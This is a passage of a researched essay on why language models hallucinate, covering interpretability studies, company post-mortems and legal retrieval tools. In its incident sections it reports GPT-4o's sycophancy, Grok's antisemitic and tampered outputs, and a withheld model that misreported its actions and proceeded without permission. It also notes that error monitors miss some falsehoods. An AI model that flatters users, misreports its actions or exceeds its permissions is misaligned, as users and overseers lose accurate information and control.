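prompt sensitivity = (1/*n*) Σ |*H*<sub>i</sub> − *H̄*|,

where *H*<sub>i</sub> is the error rate with prompt style *i*, *H̄* is the mean and *n* is the number of styles. A model with error rates of 20% and 40% on two styles would score 0.10. Model variability applies the same calculation to different models given the same prompt. High sensitivity with low variability earns the label "prompt-dominant", the reverse earns "model-dominant", and high scores on both earn "mixed-origin".

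"High" here means above the median of the five models, which was 0.079 for sensitivity and 0.057 for variability. A median splits the models into higher and lower scorers even if all of them are very sensitive to prompts or none is. Adding a sixth model could change the labels of the other five. One model, listed as "Gwen", falls exactly on both medians. Mistral 7B scored below both, with 0.078 for sensitivity and 0.053 for variability, so by the paper's rule its errors should be "unclassified", but the paper labels them "mixed-origin".

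Models trained on similar text will often lack the same facts, so they can make the same error even when the prompt is not at fault. This is a more basic problem with the reasoning behind the labels, because Anh-Hoang and colleagues take an error that many models share as a sign of a faulty prompt. If all five models invented a birthday for the same obscure person, variability would be low even though the prompt was clear. Low variability therefore cannot rule out a cause that the models have in common, such as pretraining or a tendency to guess.

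The raw figures of 38.3% and 18.1% are more useful than the labels, but they too are hard to interpret. The paper's example of a misleading prompt suggests that the Swiss capital is Geneva, while its example of a step-by-step prompt works through the question and gives the answer, Bern. If the prompts in the experiment also contained answers, some of the improvement came from giving the model the fact. According to a figure caption elsewhere in the paper, prompt style has only a weak effect on the error rate, which does not fit a gap of 20 points.

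The models were also old and fairly small when the study appeared in September 2025. They included LLaMA 2 with 13 billion parameters, and the largest had 67 billion. The abstract lists GPT-4 among the models evaluated, but the limitations section says the researchers did not evaluate it. The study gives some support to the advice to write clear prompts. It does not show whether errors come from missing knowledge or from guessing, because a clearer prompt might help a model recall a fact, correct a false premise, or make the model more willing to abstain.

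### Facts that a model has stored but does not recall

A model that "lacks knowledge" of a fact may never have stored it, or may have stored it but fail to produce it when asked. Researchers at Google separated these two cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and either asked it to continue or ended the passage with a question about the fact. The fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. It counted as known if the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions, two in each direction. For example, one pair might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the other which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

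GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning they failed the stricter test on 25% to 33% of them. Storage rates for popular and little-known facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but did not directly know.

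These results favor the defect explanation more clearly than the citation study does. The model contains the information but fails to produce it, and more computation often fixes this without any change in how developers reward guessing. Kim and colleagues' "semantic illusions", in which the model answers correctly once the question is reworded, are failures of the same kind.

However, the facts all come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training and other websites copy widely. The 95% to 98% figure therefore does not conflict with the theory about facts that appear only once in the training text, and it would presumably be much lower for private individuals' birthdays.

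A model that cannot recall a fact does not have to give a false answer. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, models that could not recall a fact nearly always gave a wrong answer. Less than 5% of all replies made no attempt, were only partly right or could not be checked. The prompts told the models to reply with only an answer, which probably discouraged them from abstaining, so the tests do not show how often they would have guessed in a normal conversation.

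### A refusal circuit that switches off too easily

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings and can examine what happens before an answer appears. They look for patterns of activity, called features, that tend to occur when a text involves a particular concept. They then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the output changes. A circuit is a set of connected features that together produce some behavior.

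Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default in conversations with users. When a question concerns a familiar person or topic, other features suppress them and the model answers. The model replies "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replies that it cannot find a record of him.

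To test this account, the researchers activated the circuit's "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess, instead of declining to answer.

The same mechanism appears to explain a hallucination that occurred without any intervention by the researchers. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, it had declined without any suppression. Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model could not correctly name any of his papers.

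This example fits the defect explanation well. Anthropic trained the model to decline when it lacks an answer. The model learned to do so, but the circuit responded to whether a name was familiar rather than whether the model had the answer.

The evidence comes from a few examples in one model, and the researchers chose those examples partly because their methods worked on them. They often had to push features far beyond their normal levels to change an answer. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so the circuit they found is only part of the mechanism.

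### Signals of uncertainty in other models

Later work suggests that the problem is not peculiar to Claude. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before a model produces its first word, it assigns a score to every possible token. The researchers subtracted the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention from the highest score of any other token:

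Δ = *z*<sub>answer</sub> − *z*<sub>abstain</sub>.

A model leans toward answering if Δ is zero or more and leans toward abstaining if Δ is negative. This leaning matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some internal information about which questions they could not answer. Even so, they leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

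The researchers then looked for the components of each model that affected Δ most, and found that about 5% of the model's components were typically responsible. A model processes its input in successive steps called layers. Of these components, the ones that favor answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favor abstaining mostly came later and were often too weak to reverse the lean toward an answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination on such questions is a failure of control rather than a lack of knowledge.

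The models could also have made better use of the information they had. A small separate program, trained to read the activity of these components, decided correctly whether to answer or abstain about 81% of the time, compared with 69% when the models' own preferences decided. It also cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 13%. A model whose only fault was guessing too much would rarely abstain on such questions. These models often erred in both directions, which suggests that they were bad at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

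The study covers questions that have no answer or lack the information needed to answer them. It does not cover wrong answers to ordinary answerable questions, which make up most errors on benchmarks such as SimpleQA and for which the evidence is more mixed.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, its smallest computing units, were enough to predict many wrong answers. In six models, a simple classifier using these neurons identified hallucinated answers to trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for a classifier using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. When the researchers amplified the predictive neurons, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, abandon a right answer when a user objected and follow harmful instructions. They interpret this as a general tendency to comply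 with users at the expense of the truth.

The neurons also helped predict hallucinations in the corresponding base models, so the tendency begins in pretraining. This is evidence against the idea that rewards for pleasing users create the problem, although post-training could still strengthen it.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, might predict errors by picking up clues in the question rather than the model's uncertainty. In one model, Qwen3-1.7B, all 147 refusals concerned events after the end of its training data, and nearly all questions of that type mentioned a year. A classifier could do well by detecting the year, without any information about what the model knew.

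Kazei therefore compared each probe with the best prediction from the question alone. Using the model's internal activity improved accuracy in telling refusals from wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. The gain in Llama 3.2 3B on the same questions was too small to be reliable. Internal activity improved predictions of whether Qwen's answers would be correct by about three points at most. Small models may have a clearer internal signal of whether they are about to refuse than of whether they are right.

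Kazei also triggered refusals artificially by pushing Qwen's internal state in one direction. Every reply then began like a refusal, but only about a third continued as one, and the rest went back to answering. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, while correct answers stayed correct. The signal seems to control how a reply begins, separately from the facts behind it.

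Naboulsi's citation study also tested probes on an 8-billion-parameter model. One probe, trained on general true and false statements, did no better than chance at recognizing the model's invented citations. Another, trained on the model's citations and tested on different questions, scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's activity differs between real and invented citations, but not in the same way as between true and false statements in general. A monitor built to detect one kind of falsehood may therefore miss another.

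### Why the design explanation can accommodate this evidence

Together, the studies of models' internals are the best evidence for the defect explanation. They suggest that a model can give a false answer even when it contains information that would have let it abstain. They also suggest that engineers can sometimes improve the model's decision whether to answer by reading that information better, without adding facts to the model or changing its scoring.

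A supporter of the design explanation can reply that training built the circuits. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the format of a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". In a conversation, the same model declines the question because Anthropic trained it to do so as an assistant. On this view, training that mostly rewarded answers and added some refusals near the end would be expected to produce the late and weak push toward abstention that Nguyen and colleagues found.

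Some evidence suggests that training choices affect whether a model uses these signals. Llama 3.2 3B, which had no reliable signal of coming refusals on Kazei's own questions, had by far the strongest signal of whether its answers were correct. On two established sets of trivia questions, using its internal activity improved predictions of correctness by 21 to 25 points. Kazei notes that in post-training, Meta taught Llama 3 to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Three models are too few to establish that this training made the difference.

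*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal features to find doubtful claims in its output, then rewards the model during training for correcting them. A developer who has such a signal and does not train on it is making a design choice, even if nobody sees it as one.

A weakness of this reply is that training determines nearly everything inside a language model, so a loose enough design explanation could fit any result. To remain testable, the explanation has to predict that different incentives would remove the errors without also removing too many correct answers.

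In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues moderately amplified the components that favor abstaining. The models then wrongly answered about 20% of unanswerable questions, down from about 30%, but they also needlessly abstained on about 42% of answerable ones, up from 32%. New incentives will probably produce the same trade-off if they only make a model more cautious. To do better, training would also have to improve the model's ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, an ability that is faulty according to the defect explanation.

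## Errors caused by software faults and by mistaken releases

Training can leave a model poor at judging when to abstain, and every copy of that model will have the same weakness. In a malfunction, the trained model stays the same, but faulty software or a wrong setting changes what users receive. AI companies sometimes publish post-mortems, which explain what went wrong and how engineers fixed it. Readers can use these reports to compare hallucinations with errors caused by malfunctions.

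### Faults in the software that runs a model

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began writing sentences that made no sense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to a bug introduced by an optimization. Software represents each token as a number, and the model was choosing slightly wrong numbers. Some of the small programs that do its arithmetic were giving incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips. OpenAI identified the problem seven minutes after it announced an investigation, and ChatGPT was working normally again in under eight hours.

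Few people would have mistaken that output for fact, but three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025 were harder to recognize. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the earliest to 5 August, when its system began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished extending the fix to its own services and Google Cloud on 16 September.

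On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the reply, so an answer in English might contain a Thai greeting. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. Anthropic says only a small subset of users might have seen such text, but gives no percentage.

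The remaining fault could, in principle, have produced an error much like a hallucination. Before the software picks a token, it finds the candidates with the highest probabilities. New code released in late August exposed an older bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, and the bug sometimes made this step drop the most probable token. If a model gave "Canberra" a 90% probability as the capital of Australia and "Sydney" 6%, dropping "Canberra" would make "Sydney" the most likely answer, even though the model had ranked the right answer first. Anthropic does not report any false statement of this kind or say how many requests the bug affected. It confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it, and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but withdrew the new code from all three.

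Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The tests missed it partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler bug was especially hard to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic's engineers struggled to reproduce these faults, whereas anyone can get a chatbot to invent something by asking about enough obscure acronyms. In this respect, the malfunctions looked more like random anomalies than hallucinations do.

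Hallucination continued after the software was repaired. In November 2025, about two months after the repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented an investment fund called PGGB. One example cannot show whether the faults had raised the rate of false statements, and Anthropic did not publish that rate from before or after the repairs.

A routing fault could raise the error rate if it sent questions to a less capable model. In August 2026, a ChatGPT subscriber wrote in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the company had acknowledged and fixed such a fault. The fault had reportedly moved about 3% of turns on two of ChatGPT's more powerful settings to the smaller GPT-5.5-mini. This is a customer's account rather than a post-mortem, but if it is right, the repair would have removed only the smaller model's extra errors, and users would still have met the larger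 model's errors.

### Decisions that companies reversed

Some errors begin on a particular day because a company changed something on purpose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes two such changes and one bug, which together made the tool seem to get worse inconsistently.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before it answers, because long delays made the program appear frozen. In the company's tests, the change had made results slightly worse and waits much shorter. Users complained, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had revealed no harm, but performance later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set. Anthropic removed the instruction on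 20 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug in a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. The software instead deleted it at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made earlier choices. The bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find it and fixed it on 10 April.

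Outside evidence partly supports this account. InfoQ (2026) reported on an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching code first toward editing it first. The symptoms she described closely match the post-mortem, though the post-mortem does not confirm everything in her audit.

The best-known release to be reversed was an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

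The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

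Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, receives written instructions before a user's message. In February 2025, users found a line in these instructions telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) quoted xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin, who said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation and that the company removed it once people pointed it out.

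On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. In a statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company also said that someone had circumvented its review process and that it had reversed the change.

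In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update on the night of 7 July that had brought back old instructions. Engineers removed lines from the instructions to find which ones caused the behavior, and identified three. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

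### Four questions to ask about an error

These cases suggest a test for distinguishing a malfunction from other errors. In a clear malfunction, the system departed from its specification (the code and settings the company intended to run), the error had a start date, a rollback ended it, and nobody had predicted it.

| Case | Departed from specification? | Start date? | Did a rollback or repair end it? | Had anyone predicted it? |
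|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's nonsense | Yes | 20 February 2024 | Yes, within hours | Apparently not |
| Claude's three faults | Yes | 5 August and late August 2025 | Yes | No, though Anthropic had met a related bug in December 2024 |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Yes | 26 March 2026 | Yes | No |
| Claude Code's reduced reasoning | No | 4 March 2026 | Yes | Partly, in Anthropic's tests |
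| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Not in its software, but it broke OpenAI's behavior guidelines | 24–25 April 2025 | Yes | Partly, by testers |
| Grok in February and May | Yes, because nobody had approved the instructions | February and 14 May 2025 | Yes | Apparently not |
| Grok in July | Disputed | 7 July 2025, by xAI's account | Partly | Unclear |
| An invented citation | No | None | No | Yes, in kind |

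If a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent and gets a case that does not exist, the software has probably run as intended, by choosing likely tokens. The answer conflicts with OpenAI's published preference for no answer over a wrong one, but engineers would find no incorrect setting to fix. No release introduced the problem either. In the models Naboulsi tested, most of the increase in invented citations came when base models were first trained to imitate example answers. A developer who went back to the base model would lose the assistant and most of the genuine citations.

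People had also predicted this kind of error, though not the particular case, and developers routinely test new models for it. On all four questions, the answer for an invented citation is therefore the opposite of the answer for a clear malfunction.

An increase in the rate of hallucination can begin with a particular release, even if hallucination itself did not. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gave slightly more wrong answers on AA-Omniscience than Fable 5 did. Going back to Fable 5, if it were still available, would remove only the increase, because Fable 5 also gives wrong answers.

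Knowing when a problem started and whether a rollback ended it helps to locate the cause, but does not show whether the cause was a fault. The shorter reasoning in Claude Code had a start date and ended with a rollback, yet the software did what Anthropic wanted. To distinguish this case from the deleted reasoning, one has to ask whether the software behaved as specified, which can be hard for people outside the company to answer.

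### Cases that the questions do not settle

After the update, GPT-4o behaved consistently with the code and rewards OpenAI had chosen, but its sycophancy went against the company's Model Spec, the published guidelines for how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. Whether the update broke its specification depends on whether that term refers to the Model Spec or to the code and rewards.

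It is also unclear whether anyone predicted the result. Some expert testers told OpenAI before the launch that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. Trial users liked the update and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for sycophancy, so the company released it. However, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and rewarding a model for users' approval is an obvious way to encourage it. The effect was unintended, but this kind of effect was foreseeable, so "mistaken release" is a better description than "malfunction". The case fits the design explanation because a choice about rewards produced the behavior while the software worked.

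In another case, ChatGPT began using metaphors about goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, though the pattern may have started earlier. An optional "Nerdy" personality, available at the time, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The reward for training that personality had favored replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The pattern also spread to replies without the personality, probably in part because developers reused the model's output as training examples.

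OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which had begun training before the company found the cause. A goblin in a metaphor is not a false statement, but the case shows that an error can be unforeseen without being a malfunction, since nobody seems to have predicted it and no software had failed. It also shows that rollbacks are less informative than they might appear, because the effects of a feature's training rewards can persist in later models after a company withdraws the feature.

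xAI's own explanation of the July Grok incident is in doubt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that, days before the incident, xAI had openly told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to Maginative (2025), Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the instructions, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model. If he was right, restoring the previous instructions could not have fully fixed the problem.

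The newer Grok 4 soon had a related problem. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme about the earlier Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said the model also looked up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. xAI adjusted the instructions again. Both behaviors could occur without a software fault in a model that had a search tool and no suitable answer of its own.

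A company has an interest in calling an embarrassing error a bug, because a bug sounds accidental and temporary. Outsiders can check that description more easily if they can see the instructions, as users could when they found the line about Musk and Trump. They can rarely inspect the rewards used in training, so a claim that software alone caused an error deserves more caution when the company gives no technical detail. Anthropic and OpenAI both named the failed components in their bug reports, which makes those accounts more credible than ones that only mention a glitch.

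Companies can also stop an error before it reaches users by withholding a model. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It later promised to treat both as possible reasons to withhold a model. In September 2026, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal found that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and sometimes went ahead without asking permission, according to Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026).

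## How deployment choices change the errors users meet

After a developer releases a model, deployers decide how people will encounter it. They choose the task, decide whether the model can look things up and in which documents, and write instructions that may ask for sources or let the model decline to answer. They also design the screen where answers appear, add any warnings, and decide who checks the output. These choices don't change the trained model, so any effect they have on the error rate comes from deployment.

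### The task and access to documents

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without web search. Each conversation began with one of 950 questions about law, medicine, research or programming, and a second model, playing the user, asked follow-up questions. Claude had to cite sources for its factual claims, and an automated judge looked them up, reading the full text where necessary. Without web search, about 60% of the claims had a source that did not exist or did not support them. With search, a little over 30% did. For programming, where citations are unusual, the judge looked for invented software packages and functions instead.

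The researchers deliberately included obscure subjects, so both figures are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary use. On easier tasks, search removes nearly all the errors. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5, with reasoning and web search, answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's short questions correctly. Deployers should therefore see far fewer errors when users want single facts stated on a web page than when users want long answers drawn from specialist sources.

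Error rates also vary with location. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a study by Curran and colleagues, who gave three 2024 models the same legal scenarios set in different cities. The hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The models had presumably seen more text about Californian law than about the law of New South Wales. A company that launched the same assistant in Los Angeles and Sydney should expect more errors in Sydney.

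### Legal research tools that search before answering

Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt, so the model can draw on that text as well as on what it learned in training. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch says in the Communications of the ACM article *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations* that retrieval "doesn't change the base LLM". Sellers of legal research tools promoted retrieval as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

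Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions before the test so they could not pick ones the tools had gotten wrong, and they graded every answer by hand. Most were general research questions or concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law. The rest were about simple facts of cases or contained a false premise.

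An answer counted as hallucinated if it included a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without sources. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
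| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's overall hallucination rate only because it failed to fully answer most questions. It searched articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, while Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool also searched cases and statutes. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to include a mistake.

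GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when it had no documents to draw on, according to LLRX. Retrieval probably reduced hallucinations, but this comparison may exaggerate by how much, because Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Such an instruction can increase guessing.

The companies and some commentators objected to the study. Its first version left out Westlaw's main AI tool, and LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported complaints that the study compared unlike products. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to that tool three times, but granted it after the first version appeared, and the researchers added the results. LexisNexis said its own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination", according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To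 Hallucinate*. That could be true of everyday questions, since Magesh and colleagues chose difficult ones and did not try to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

The tests ran from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a new generation of its tool. The range of 17% to 33% therefore describes products from more than two years ago, and later tests have had mixed results.

In July 2025, Vals AI tested three legal tools and ChatGPT with web search on 200 research questions as part of *VLAIR*, its series of tests of legal software. The legal tools were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT was 80%. All four outscored a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI. The legal tools averaged six points higher than ChatGPT on citation quality, which suggests that the choice of documents still matters. Companies could withdraw before publication, and the published results do not cover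 LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools from both companies that compare the law in all 50 US states. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, Westlaw's tool was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. STARA, a research system that some of them had helped develop, scored 83%, or 92% after they corrected omissions in the government survey used as the answer key. They did not fully correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, but when they checked three questions, only 5 of the 47 states that Westlaw's tool had apparently added by mistake turned out to be correct.

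Some of the commercial tools' problems came from product settings. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context for their questions. Lexis+ AI answered 66% of 24 questions correctly when asked about all the states at once and 83% when asked about three at a time. That is only four more correct answers, but nothing changed except the search mode.

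### How retrieval fails

Search software can fetch the wrong document. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool cited a real case by another judge, probably because one party's surname was Luther. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that the document existed. Many search systems match documents by similar wording, but a legal source also has to come from the right court, place and period.

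Even when a search finds the right document, the passage with the answer may not reach the model, because products often pass on only part of what they find. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a "packing failure". Fetching more text makes the answer more likely to be in the prompt but can also make it harder for the model to pick out, so it does not reliably help.

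A model can also misread the right document. Westlaw's tool got the US Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* backwards. The court had held that a lender's receipt of collateral does not count as a return of part of the loan money. Magesh and colleagues found reasoning errors in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and poor retrieval in 20%. For Lexis+ AI, the figures were 28% and 47%. A hallucination could have several causes, and the researchers could not see exactly which text each model had received, but the two companies apparently needed to improve different parts of their products.

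*FAIR-RAG* (2025) examined 200 errors on general-knowledge questions and attributed 32.5% to failed retrieval and 31.0% to a wrong answer despite correct evidence. Misreading a supplied document fits the view that errors are defects fairly well, since the fact is in the prompt and a better model would use it. Deployers who choose a small model to save money particularly risk this kind of error. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), four small models received passages containing the answers, and in most of their failures the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage.

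A model can attach a claim to a real source that does not contain it. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper limits the test to questions whose answers do not change. The 2026 audit of Google's AI Overviews found the same problem in many accurate summaries. These errors are harder to catch than an invented title because the reader has to open the source and understand it.

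The way a product displays citations can hide its errors. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing it. They suspected that the software added citations after the model wrote its answer, and left out any case that Westlaw marks as no longer good law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the citations also removed the reader's best clue that the statement was wrong.

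### Instructions to cite or abstain

A deployer's instructions can make these problems worse. The post-trained models that Naboulsi tested, which had no search tool, invented citations far more often when a prompt asked for them. A deployer who requires sources should give the model a way to find them and allow it to report that it found none.

Allowing models to abstain may not be enough to stop them from guessing. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings, or legal conclusions, the court had attributed to a case it cited. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct option with a similar holding from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models still chose a holding for 38% to 86% of those passages. They were mostly inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, and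 stronger ones might abstain more reliably.

Demir also tested a check that a deployer could add without retraining anything. The check uses a "decision model", which is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the software accepted an answer from the most accurate text-generating model only if a decision model agreed, the number of wrong citations fell by half. A person would have to review the cases where the models disagreed.

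A cautious model can also abstain when a right answer is available. The most cautious decision model, Jev, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the passages with no right option, but it abstained on 26% of those that had one. The text-generating models abstained on less than 8% of the passages with a right option. A law firm might accept many unnecessary lookups to avoid one wrong citation in court, while a shop probably would not accept as many to avoid one wrong answer about its opening hours.

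### Confident answers and general warnings

The way an answer is presented affects whether people check it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to false output. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies tended to make people rely less on wrong answers, whereas explanations could make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. The reviewers suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

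Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy. In one of the reviewed experiments, people choosing a car enjoyed an AI search tool more than a conventional search engine, even when it led them to less accurate decisions. A deployer that chooses between two designs by user ratings could therefore pick the one that misleads more people.

Deployers often add a general warning, which is easy to add but seems to do little. The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed diagnostic advice. In another experiment, an intervention made people more skeptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of the specific falsehoods they read. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that detailed labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot, but that none of the labels tested made people less susceptible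 to its advice. That experiment concerned sycophancy, so it is only indirect evidence about false facts.

Specific warnings look more promising than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three areas. This suggests that a bank's assistant should tell customers to check fees against the price list, not merely that AI can be wrong. Respondents to a survey, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), also disliked vague, repeated warnings and preferred phrases such as "verify results". The survey doesn't show whether such phrases make people check.

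### Human review and automation bias

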